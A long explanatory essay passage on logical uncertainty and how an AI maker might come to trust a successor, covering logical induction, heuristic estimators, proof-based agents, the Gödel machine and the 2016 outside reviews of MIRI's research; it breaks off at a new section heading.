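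*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that learns from frequencies, using a sequence of enormous powers of 3 as an example. One of them is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. But about 30.1% (log₁₀ 2) of powers of 3 begin with a 1, so 30.1% is the sensible estimate of the probability that this one does. The algorithm looks for a simple class of sentences that contains the one in question, checks that no simple test can pick out a part of the class where the frequency of true sentences is different, and then uses the frequency for the whole class. The algorithm was not designed to satisfy the laws of probability, even in the limit.

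*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a learner that sees the results of small computations and has to predict the results of larger ones. The learner chooses among forecasters by their track records. This is difficult because results arrive late, and a forecaster can make many related predictions before the learner finds out whether any of them was right.

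They illustrate this with fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and the fourth 1,000 times, and they see each result only after making all their predictions about that coin. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error. A sensible forecaster who always says 50% gets a penalty of 1/4 each time, about 278 in total over the 1,111 predictions. A gambler who is always certain of heads gets a penalty of 0 per prediction when a coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails. If the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler's total is at most 111, so the gambler looks far better than the sensible forecaster. The next coin, with 10,000 predictions, could reverse the ranking.

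Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions made after the result of the last counted prediction is known, so each coin counts only once. The gambler's average penalty is 1/2 per coin, against 1/4 for the sensible forecaster, so after enough coins the comparison favors the sensible forecaster.

EvOp may have to ignore nearly all of the evidence, so it can take an extremely long time to learn. Its guarantee holds only if one of the forecasters is making the best possible predictions. A reviewer found gaps in the proof, and Jessica Taylor, one of the authors, then published clarifications. The proof covers random sequences. The authors had good reason to expect similar results for fixed sequences such as the digits of pi, but they lacked a satisfactory definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to a reasoner with limited computing power.

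Neither method had the other's strength. Inductive coherence gives no reason to expect a probability of 10% for the digit of pi, and EvOp gives no reason to expect its probabilities for "this program outputs 1" and "this program does not output 1" to add up to about 1. MIRI reported that the two methods also looked hard to reconcile.

Matching observed frequencies might conflict with logical consistency. Suppose that A belongs to a class of sentences of which 70% have been true, and B to a class of which 40% have been true, but A and B are provably equivalent. A learner that uses only frequencies will give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. Logic requires the two probabilities to be equal, but the frequencies don't determine what the shared value should be. Assigning 0.55 to both sentences in every such pair would make them agree, but it could leave the estimates for both classes wrong on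 average. By contrast, a prior that draws random programs can make A and B agree, but the probability it gives them depends on which programs happen to assert them, and it need not reflect how often similar sentences have been true.

Soares thought neither algorithm was particularly interesting by itself, but he found it surprising how badly the simple methods fitted together. Later in 2016, attempts to combine their advantages led to a more general theory, logical induction. By then, researchers had been using formal proofs to model trust in successors for about three years.

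## Is there now a theory of logical uncertainty that would serve?

Those attempts led to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI set out in *Logical Induction*. It keeps the idea of testing probabilities with bets but limits the bookmaker's computing power. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes it as a weak "no Dutch book" condition, under which a bookmaker limited to efficient calculations must not be able to win unlimited amounts without risking unlimited losses.

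Logical induction is a convincing account of how a reasoner's probabilities should behave in the long run. But it puts almost no limits on them at any particular time, including when a maker has to approve or reject its successor.

### Beliefs as market prices

In an imagined market, there is a share for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano Arithmetic. Like the tickets in de Finetti's argument, each share pays £1 if its sentence is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. The reasoner publishes a new price list every day and must buy or sell at those prices.

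Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems. In the paper's standard example, by day *n* it has found every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's aim is to assign good probabilities to sentences without waiting for these proofs.

A trader is a program that looks at the prices each day and places orders. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* stays below some fixed polynomial in *n*. With a limit of *n*³ steps, for example, it gets 1,000 steps on day 10 and a billion on day 1,000. This limit soon becomes too small for a search through all 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits.

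A trader's performance is complicated to measure, because many of its shares will be in sentences that nobody has settled. The paper considers every combination of truth values that the theorems found so far don't rule out. If a trader has paid 60p for a share in an open question, its net worth is 40p in some of these cases and minus 60p in others. Once someone proves the sentence, its net worth is 40p in every case that is left.

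On each day, a trader has a net worth in each case still open. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

A trader can make money even if nobody ever settles the sentences it buys. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20p and ten of B at 30p spends £5. When the proof of "A or B" arrives, at least ten of the shares must be worth £1 each, so the trader is at least £5 ahead. The criterion therefore penalises prices that are inconsistent with each other, as well as prices that turn out to be wrong.

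### A trader that has found a pattern

Suppose a program outputs an even number on every input, but nobody has proved that it always does. Running the program on input *n* would prove the sentence "the output on input *n* is even", but each run takes ten days. Every day the market offers a share in a new such sentence for 60p.

A trader buys one share, waits ten days for the proof, collects £1 and buys a share in the latest sentence. It makes 40p each time, which adds up to £4 after 100 days and £400 after 10,000. It never risks more than 60p of its own money, and nothing limits its gains, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor can't offer these shares at 60p for ever.

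Slower proofs would not protect the market, because exploitation is defined without regard to how long the trader has to wait. If the proofs took ten days, then a hundred, then a thousand, the trader would still make 40p on each of infinitely many purchases.

A simplified market with two traders shows how trading corrects the price. One trader has noticed the pattern and always bets all its money on "even". The other, the doubter, treats each output as a coin toss and bets half its money on "even" and half on "odd". The pattern trader starts with £1 and the doubter with £9. The price of an "even" share is the fraction of all the money bet on "even".

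In the first bet, the pattern trader's £1 and the doubter's £4.50 make up £5.50 of the £10, all on "even", so the price is 55p. Once "even" is proved, each £1 bet on it returns £1/0.55, or about £1.82. The pattern trader now has £1.82 and the doubter £8.18, so the next price is 59p.

| Bets settled | Pattern trader | Doubter | Next price of "even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.00 | £9.00 | 55p |
| 1 | £1.82 | £8.18 | 59p |
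| 3 | £4.71 | £5.29 | 74p |
| 5 | £7.80 | £2.20 | 89p |
| 10 | £9.91 | £0.09 | 99.6p |

The price rises because money moves to the trader who predicts better. The pattern trader also finds it harder to profit, since a share that costs 99.6p can gain at most 0.4p.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

A real logical inductor has to set prices that no efficient trader can exploit, even one that reacts to today's prices. This can lead to a paradox, as with the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50p". If the price is below 50p, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50p would therefore profit at any price.

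The paper avoids this by requiring that a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader might buy one share at 40p, buy less as the price rises, and sell one share at 60p. At some price in between, here 50p, it neither buys nor sells.

When there are many sentences, a trader's orders for one may depend on the price of another, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. Suppose we adjust a price list by adding to each price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping every price between £0 and £1. According to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, if the adjustment is continuous, it leaves at least one price list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost £1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit.

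The algorithm tries price lists until it finds one close enough to this ideal that the trader can gain at most £1/2ⁿ on day *n*. The trader's total gain is therefore at most £1/2 + £1/4 + £1/8 + … = £1.

This deals with only one trader, so the algorithm combines all the efficient traders into a single "trading firm". As Oscar Cunningham explained in the discussion below Yuan's post, if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders and adds one to the firm each day. It also gives each trader a budget and shrinks any order that could lose more than the trader has. It multiplies the orders of trader number *k*, with a budget of *b* pounds, by 1/2^(*k*+*b*), so traders further down the list count for less.

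With these weights, all the traders together can lose at most £2. The firm as a whole gains less than £1, so no trader can have a weighted gain of more than £3. Before weighting, that is a gain of at most

£3 × 2^(*k*+*b*)

This is finite for every trader, so none of them exploits the market, but it can be large. The tenth trader on the list, with a budget of £1, might gain as much as £6,144. If it were the trader that made 40p from each even output, the proof would allow it about 15,000 profitable purchases before the prices had to improve.

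### What a logical inductor learns

*Logical Induction* proves most of its results by describing a trader that would get rich if the result were false. For example, the price of each sentence must eventually settle, because if it kept swinging between 40p and 60p, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. Similar arguments show that the final prices are coherent.

The more impressive results are about prices before any proofs arrive. If an efficient program can list theorems endlessly, one a day, then the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* must approach £1, however long its proof is. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After enough of Ramanujan's claims had proved correct, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before checking it.

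A logical inductor also learns how sentences constrain one another. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs on the latest input must eventually add up to about £1, even if nobody can yet tell which is right. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices must eventually add up to about £3. This property covers everything that inductive coherence required.

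The same criterion covers learning from frequencies. If no efficient method can predict certain far-off digits of pi better than chance, even with access to the market's prices, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10p. The criterion also resolves the conflict that arises when two sentences are equivalent but one belongs to a class whose members are true 70% of the time and the other to a class whose members are true 40% of the time. One trader would profit if the two sentences' prices stayed apart, and others would profit if the shared price were predictably too high or too low over a long series of such pairs.

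The paper's result on calibration is more qualified. Among the sentences in a series that a logical inductor prices at about 80p, the proportion that are true will settle at about 80% if it settles at all. But it can keep swinging in a series like the coins that simple learners failed on, where one coin decides 1,000 predictions and the next decides 10,000. A logical inductor will still price each of these predictions at about 50p if nothing better is possible, but its record can look badly calibrated for long periods.

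If Peano Arithmetic can neither prove nor refute a sentence, the sentence's final price is strictly between 0 and £1. The price can't fall to 0, because a trader with £1 could then buy one share for 50p, another for 25p, another for 12.5p and so on as it fell. The trader would never spend more than £1, but in the cases where the sentence is true would end up with infinitely many shares worth £1 each. A related result is that any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets positive probability, including Peano Arithmetic, to which Demski's 2012 prior gave zero.

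Some of the results concern programs, as a maker's questions about a successor would. Suppose a program never stops but Peano Arithmetic can't prove this. A logical inductor can't become certain that the program never stops, but for any computable function *f*, it learns to give almost no probability to the program stopping within *f*(*n*) steps. It also learns what its own current probabilities are and, roughly, to trust its later probabilities more than its current ones.

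"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and the paper proves that ten more follow. One of the other five is Gaifman's condition, which no computable method can combine with coherence in the limit. Deriving so much from one criterion is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning, though the paper calls it a partial solution.

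How much it captures depends partly on which patterns an efficient program can express. In the discussion of Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, argued that a logical inductor would learn any analogy between two areas of mathematics that could be turned into predictions about sentences. He suggested that if mathematicians have a mental procedure for making creative leaps, an efficient trader could presumably use it too. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, doubted that many real analogies could be written as two matching lists of sentences.

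### Why this is not enough to judge a successor

A logical inductor must *eventually* price the even outputs at 99p or more and keep them there, but the proof sets no limit on how long this takes. If the trader that detects the pattern is 100th on the list instead of tenth, the bound allows it to gain up to about £7.6 × 10³⁰. At a gain of 40p per purchase, that is about 2 × 10³¹ purchases. Designers could put the traders they thought most useful near the top of the list, but they would need to know in advance which patterns mattered.

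No logical inductor can remove this problem completely. *Logical Induction* proves that no program can calculate, for every sentence and margin of error, a deadline after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of £1 if the sentence is a theorem. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence is a theorem of Peano Arithmetic, which no program can do. We would search for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence were a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it weren't, its price would settle below £1 and miss the deadline for some margin.

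This result covers all sentences at once, so useful deadlines may still be possible for some restricted class, such as claims about successors with a particular simple design. The authors say they aimed for clear theorems rather than efficient algorithms, and they leave the trade-off between running time and speed of learning as an open problem.

"Logical Induction" doesn't give a definite running time for its algorithm, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm goes through the traders and the possible price lists. The algorithm finds prices by trying one list after another, so it would be hopelessly slow in practice, and the paper calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also has no way to focus on chosen sentences. A maker would want to concentrate on the successor it is considering, but the algorithm prices whatever sentences its traders happen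 to trade.

A more basic problem is that the criterion allows any finite number of bad days. The paper points out that if we take a logical inductor and set every price to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor. The same is true if we replace its prices for the first billion days with random numbers. *If the maker has to decide on one of those days, the theory gives it no reason to trust the price it sees.*

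Suppose that a price of 99.97p for "this successor will keep its maker's goals" would be high enough for a chain of 30 approvals, and the maker sees that price in the market on day 1,000. The price might reflect long experience with similar programs, or it might be left over from before the market had any data on them. The criterion does not distinguish these cases on day 1,000.

The theory partly answers Soares and Fallenstein's worry that an agent might judge most things well and successors badly. If the maker faced an endless series of claims about successors, and the proportion of true claims settled down, a logical inductor could not stay overconfident about them on average. The same holds for any part of the series that an efficient program can pick out. But if the maker judged only 100 successors, all 100 judgements could be wrong without violating the criterion. In de Finetti's argument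 a single guaranteed loss shows that something is wrong, whereas a logical inductor can lose any finite amount and still meet the criterion. That is reasonable for a reasoner who can learn from losing, but it doesn't help a maker whose first mistake may be permanent.

### What is missing for decisions

A maker also needs to turn its probabilities into a choice. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction in their work on trust between agents, but argue that it doesn't yet support updateless decision theory, which they want to use. In this theory, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned about its situation.

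Their example is a game with a predictor who is never wrong. The predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for £10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent £100, but only if the agent would have paid up after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss. But if the probability of heads is *p*, a commitment to pay is worth

100 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*

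pounds on average. For a fair coin this is £45, so an updateless agent pays. It would refuse only if *p* were above 10/11.

The agent's choice therefore depends on the probabilities it started with. This is a serious problem for a logical inductor, whose early probabilities "can be almost anything". Suppose the predictor uses a far-off digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd counting as heads. On day 1 the inductor might price "this digit is odd" at 99p for no good reason. An agent that relied on this price would refuse to pay, even if it later learned to price such sentences at 50p.

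An agent that always used its latest probabilities would calculate the digit, find that it was odd and refuse to pay. Demski and colleagues describe another version of their game, in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses first. The agent should use these tosses to estimate the bias if the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing them, but should ignore them if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, using them when that is an advantage and otherwise ignoring them.

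To ask what it would have done with a different observation, the agent needs a clear idea of what it has learned at each step. This is fairly easy with a camera, since the observation is the image the agent receives. An hour of thinking, however, may change thousands of prices a little without establishing any new fact. One proposal is therefore to treat the agent's whole price list as its observation.

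On any given day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all of tomorrow's prices would be far longer than any of these. The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain the prices of such long sentences, so the agent has no sensible probabilities for what it might think tomorrow.

Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues sketch in an appendix, proposed a variant called Bayesian logical induction. It begins with a logical inductor that already respects the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". It keeps that inductor's prices for ordinary sentences, apart from some rounding, and adds probabilities for the large sentences that describe future price lists. Two rules connect them:

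1. If the reasoner learns that tomorrow's price list is L, it adopts the prices in L.
2. Today's price for each ordinary sentence is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how probable each list is.

Suppose that A costs 60p today and B costs 50p, and that only two price lists are possible tomorrow. The first has A at 90p and B at 20p, and the second has A at 40p and B at 70p. For A, the rule requires the first list to have a probability of 0.4, because 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60. The same probability has to work for B, and it does, since 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50. Tomorrow the reasoner learns which list is correct and updates on it by Bayes' rule, treating the result of its own thinking as an observation, like a camera image.

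The two rules don't determine the probabilities of the lists, however. A reasoner could also satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have given every actual change a probability of zero. This would be absurd, because its prices for ordinary sentences probably show that it expects some change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete and that large sentences need further rules.

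The agent also has to estimate what would happen if it took each possible action, which requires conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. *Logical Induction* gives the example of an inductor that, on day 17, hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences. If it prices "A and B" at 12p and B at 1p, the probability of A given B is 1,200%. The paper caps such values at 100%, but this doesn't make them more useful for choosing an action.

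Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further requirements would help. The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent who believes a general law should believe each instance of it at least as strongly, including instances too long for it to have evaluated. Martín Soto suggested the second requirement. Soto and Demski had already used additional conditions to define an updateless agent in 2023, but the 2025 paper describes the result as "not a very good one". The 2025 paper's theorems about trust don't use this machinery.

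### Heuristic arguments

Logical induction describes how a reasoner's beliefs should develop over unlimited time. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, has instead studied what estimate a particular argument supports, given that later arguments may change that estimate.

Mathematicians often reason like this. Yuan mentions that a reasonable first guess at the probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, and that people have used such guesses to argue that there are no more Fermat primes. These are primes of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1, and the only known ones are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. Adding up 1/ln N for all the later numbers of this form gives an expected total of only about 0.09 more primes. But these numbers are all odd, which doubles their chance of being prime, so the estimate rises to 0.18. The first of them, 4,294,967,297, accounts for half of that total,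 so when we learn that it is divisible by 641, the estimate falls back to 0.09.

Each of these steps gives the best estimate based on what we have noticed so far, and a new observation can raise or lower it. None of them is a proof, because no further argument can overturn a correct proof in a sound formal system.

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) aims to make this kind of reasoning precise. It describes a hypothetical algorithm, called a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns an estimate. The main principle is to estimate the average of the product of two quantities as the product of their averages when there is no information about how they are related. For two events, this means estimating the probability that both happen by multiplying their probabilities.

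Suppose a program picks a whole number at random from 1 to 1,000,000 and does something harmful only if two safety checks both fail. One check fails on multiples of 4 and the other on multiples of 10. If we assume the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%. Someone then points out that each check fails only on even numbers. Half the numbers are even, and among those, half are multiples of 4 and a fifth are multiples of 10. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 5%. This happens to be exactly right, because the checks both fail on exactly the multiples of 20, which are 5% of the numbers.

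An estimator that worked for large programs would be valuable because a maker could apply it to the successor's actual code at the time of the decision, without needing a long series of similar cases. It could also help with failures too rare to find by testing. For example, three independent safeguards that each fail once in a thousand runs would all fail together only once in a billion runs.

In 2022, nobody had an estimator with all the properties that Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted. One difficulty is accepting good arguments without being misled by bad ones. Someone who wanted a high estimate of harm could point out only the connections that raise it, much as one can manipulate a simple prior by choosing which true implications to reveal.

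Later work clarified the requirements but found further difficulties. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano and colleagues argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If an estimate is predictably too low, the estimator should already have raised it. They also considered a requirement that is easier to test, that the errors should average zero over some range of problems, but found obstacles to meeting it even in two fairly simple cases.

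*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compares two kinds of method on small language models. One searches for inputs that make a rare output more likely, then corrects for having favoured them. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from it. Both did better than plain random sampling, and searching for inputs did best. This is a useful advance on ordinary testing, but it is still far from deriving a reliable estimate from a program's structure.

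Even a good heuristic estimator might not give a maker the confidence it needs. Suppose the three safeguards share a hidden flaw that disables all of them once in 10,000 runs. Until somebody notices the flaw, the estimate of one failure in a billion is too low by a factor of about 100,000, and nothing in the argument for it reveals the mistake.

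## Why is formal proof used in its place?

In 2013, researchers who wanted to model trust in successors had neither logical induction nor heuristic estimators, but formal proof was available. Logicians had worked out most of its theory by the 1930s, and computers had been checking proofs for decades.

MIRI thought it "unlikely that real-world agents would base their behavior entirely on formal proofs", but its researchers had several reasons for studying such agents anyway.

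### A language for claims about programs

To study an agent that is unsure what a program does, we need a way to write down claims about programs. Soares called logic "the main tool mathematics has" for this. He said MIRI would be happy to use better tools when they became available, and that its work on logical uncertainty was an attempt to develop some.

The language of Peano Arithmetic can describe reasoning as well as calculation. Once each sentence has a code number, a single number can encode a whole proof, just as 4,218,750 = 2¹ × 3³ × 5⁷ encodes the sequence 1, 3, 7. Checking the proof is then a calculation on that number. "Peano Arithmetic proves S" therefore becomes the statement that some number encodes a correct proof whose last line is S, which is a statement about numbers.

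Formal proof is used because a maker has to judge its successor's reasoning, among other things. If the successor searches for proofs before it acts, the maker can state exact claims about what those proofs will establish.

Other general models of agents can't do this. Soares mentions AIXI, an idealised agent that learns about its surroundings by considering every environment that a computer program could produce. No program can compute AIXI, so a world that contains AIXI is not one of the environments it considers. AIXI therefore can't represent another agent like itself or decide whether to trust one.

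But logic doesn't determine which claims to prove, and nobody knows how to write "the general will run the war well" as a sentence of arithmetic.

### One proof for every action

Proof also fits the Vingean principle, since a maker can prove something about all of a successor's actions without working out any of them.

Suppose a successor controls a medicine pump and chooses each dose by a method too complicated for its maker to follow. The last line of its program gives the patient the chosen dose or 10 milligrams, whichever is smaller. The maker can prove in two steps that no patient ever gets more than 10 milligrams at a time. If the chosen dose is 10 or less, the patient gets that dose. If it is more than 10, the patient gets exactly 10.

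If the pump has 300 yes-or-no sensors, it can make about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different observations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No maker could list what the successor would do after each one, but the proof still has only two steps.

This proof is easy because the limit holds no matter how the successor chooses its doses. It rules out an overdose, but it doesn't show that the medicine will cure anyone. To prove that, the maker would have to show that the successor reasons well. If the successor relies on proofs in the same formal system as the maker, that requirement leads to the Löbian obstacle.

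### What people do when mistakes are very costly

Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that people often use formal logical systems when they need extremely high reliability, as with autopilot software. The high-confidence reasoning they suggested for dangerous changes might therefore have to resemble formal verification.

Proof suits this purpose because it doesn't become less reliable as the number of cases grows. Even millions of successful tests leave some chance of failure, whereas the proof about the pump covers every observation. The proof can still mislead if the safe limit was really 5 milligrams, or if a valve sticks and the pump doesn't follow the program. But these are errors in the assumptions, which the maker can list and check separately.

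The autopilot example is good evidence that proof can check particular conditions, but weaker evidence that proof is a good model of the whole decision to trust a more capable agent. Engineers verify conditions that someone has managed to state, and they also test the aircraft and install backup systems. An autopilot is also much more like the drone than like the general. Soares and Fallenstein claimed only that formal logic seemed "like a good starting point".

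### Finding out exactly what goes wrong

Suppose an agent that reasons with probabilities refuses to build a successor that is obviously better than itself. It would be hard to tell whether the agent had a poor prior, too little evidence or too little time to think, or whether the way it reasons about other reasoners is flawed.

The proof model rules out the first three explanations, because researchers can give the agent true axioms and unlimited time. If it still can't approve the successor, the fault must be in the form of its reasoning, and researchers can check the attempted proof line by line to find the step that no rule allows.

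Soares described this as using a symptom to learn about an underlying ailment. He said MIRI's researchers tried to design a safe system in theory, running on a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, and looked for obstacles they didn't know how to overcome even then. They didn't usually choose problems by imagining a disaster and working backwards, he said.

In an email that Soares attached to his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the main benefit of such work came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. He didn't expect complicated proofs to carry over to real AI systems, and he thought the ideas that did would probably be so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

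This is a good reason to use proofs to find problems. It is a weaker reason to believe that other kinds of agent will have the same problems, because an obstacle in a simplified model may be there only because of the simplification. The simplest proof-based agents keep some features of the original problem and drop others:

| Feature of the original problem | In the proof model |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Kept: one proof covers actions that nobody has listed |
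| Self-reference | Kept: a system can express claims about its own proofs |
| Limits of deduction | Partly kept: some true sentences have no proof |
| Degrees of belief | Dropped: the agent has a proof or it doesn't |
| Learning from evidence | Dropped: a thousand successes don't prove the next one |
| Cost of computation | Dropped: a proof counts however long it takes to find |

The third row leaves out an important change. The reasoner in front of the glass box lacked only time, and with enough of it could have proved where the ball would come out. In the proof model, the agent has unlimited time and is stuck only when no proof exists. A lack of time and a lack of proof both leave the agent unable to settle some questions, but not necessarily the same ones.

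### The Gödel machine

The idea of an agent that acts on proofs about itself was ten years old by 2013. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two parts. One interacts with the outside world using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the memory contained at the start (including the machine's own code), how the environment may respond, and which events count as rewards or penalties. They also define the machine's goal, typically to get as much reward as possible, on average, over the rest of its lifetime.

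The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof about that rewrite. The machine carries out the rewrite only if the proof ends in a sentence of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Here u is the expected value of the machine's future rewards. The new code can replace everything in the old program, including the proof searcher.

The machine can compare rewriting itself with staying as it is without calculating the total reward from either option. Suppose it has a million steps left to run and earns rewards by attempting a task that takes 100 steps. It finds a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install and cuts each attempt to 50 steps. The rewrite would give it time for 19,980 attempts instead of 10,000. As long as extra attempts are worth something, the machine can prove that it should switch without knowing how much reward an attempt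 brings.

### In what sense its changes are optimal

A machine that accepted the first improvement it found might miss a better one. To rule this out, Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another.

This follows from the right-hand side of the target theorem. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite worth 100 points but would soon find another worth 200, and making the first would rule out the second. "Keep searching" is worth almost 200 points, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and the machine should not be able to prove it. If the machine could still make the second rewrite after the first, the value of switching now would also include the value of the second rewrite.

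"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what this particular machine would otherwise have gone on to do. Much better programs may exist that its searcher would never find. A machine that never proved a target theorem would also satisfy the claim without improving.

The theorem's stated assumptions are that the axioms are consistent and that someone can define the machine's goal formally. Such a definition is possible for "collect as much reward as you can" but not yet for "help people".

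Consistency is not quite enough, because the argument needs the machine never to prove a false target theorem, and a consistent system can still prove false sentences. Suppose one axiom is that every press of a certain lever earns a reward, but the lever will actually break after 100 presses. The axioms may still be consistent, yet the machine might prove that it should turn itself into a program that only presses the lever.

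Things could go even worse if the lever broke before the machine had rewritten itself. Schmidhuber lets the machine record what it observes as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. The observation that a press earned nothing would then contradict the axiom. Since anything can be proved from a contradiction, the machine could prove that any rewrite was an improvement. More cautious axioms would make this less likely, and Schmidhuber allows the machine to start with a range of possible environments, but the guarantee still depends on the axioms being true.

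### What the machine has to ignore

The Gödel machine includes some of what the simplest proof models leave out. Its axioms can include probabilities for events in the environment, and its goal can account for the time it spends searching. But it assigns no probability to the target theorem itself. If a rewrite is very likely to help but the machine can't prove it, the machine must leave its code unchanged.

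Schmidhuber wasn't worried that a Gödel machine would miss useful rewrites that can't be proved useful, because he thought humans couldn't do much in those cases either. That is doubtful, since engineers regularly adopt improvements based on test results. The later Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proofs with tests for this reason.

Finding the first proof may also take far too long. The machine tries short proof-generating programs in phases. In phase *i*, a program with probability *P* gets 2ⁱ × *P* steps. If there are two possible instructions, a program of ten instructions has a probability of 1/1,024. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, it will succeed in phase 20, after at most about two million steps in total. A program of 100 instructions that also needs 1,000 steps would not finish until phase 110, when the machine may have used more than 10³³ steps.

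Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in a technical sense, because it slows any one proof-generating program by a fixed factor, however difficult the task. He expected the machine to reduce that factor later by improving its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof using the original, slow searcher.

He also held that when the machine proves one rewrite useful, it has automatically accounted for all the later rewrites that follow from it. A maker starting a long chain of successors would want to know exactly this. The Löbian obstacle could also arise here, since the later versions may search for proofs with the same axioms.

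A more modest version of the idea has attracted some recent interest. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in program verification and large language models is a reason to look again at programs that can inspect and modify themselves. If every modification has to come with a proof, we can prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing. These proofs could concern one chosen property, so they wouldn't need to show that a change was the best one available.

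### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy arranged the most detailed outside assessment of MIRI's use of logic. The funder found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it chose five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 for review, all of which MIRI considered among its best. There were twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them outside experts and four the funder's own technical advisers.

The outside experts judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. The advisers judged how much the results advanced MIRI's research agenda and whether more work like this would reduce the risks from AI.

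Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. HOL (higher-order logic) is a formal system that mathematicians and engineers use in proof-checking software. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that lets someone working in HOL reason about proofs in HOL itself, given some extra assumptions.

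The outside expert who reviewed the paper called it an important milestone towards analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves, and guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried their method on an actual program that updates itself, and HOL still had no working program for checking the embedded proofs. The reviewer considered the project high-risk and high-reward.

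The two advisers were more interested in whether the problem was real, and both doubted that it was. One expected future agents to be "heuristic reasoners", which rely on rules of thumb that usually work and use logic when it helps, but don't fundamentally work by proving theorems. If so, a difficulty in the foundations of logic might never affect them. This adviser rated the work less promising than most AI safety research.

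The other adviser, the reviewer who sided with Christiano, thought the difficulties would probably disappear for a reasoner that used probabilities and judged its own reliability from the kinds of evidence that people use. The adviser also expected that people would have to train AI systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were. Even so, the adviser rated the work about as promising as other proposals. The adviser found its assumptions somewhat less plausible than those behind some other safety research, but thought the case for its relevance was considerably stronger if they were true.

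Soares had predicted some of this before the reviews, giving a 55% chance that the advisers would rate the HOL paper "bad" for its importance to AI risk and a 15% chance that they would rate it "good". He was too pessimistic about the outside expert, giving only a 10% chance of a good review.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the research, and a year later it recommended a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the first grant was not larger because Open Philanthropy was unconvinced that MIRI's approach was more valuable than other AI safety research and had found the technical quality of the work hard to judge.

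### What Soares conceded

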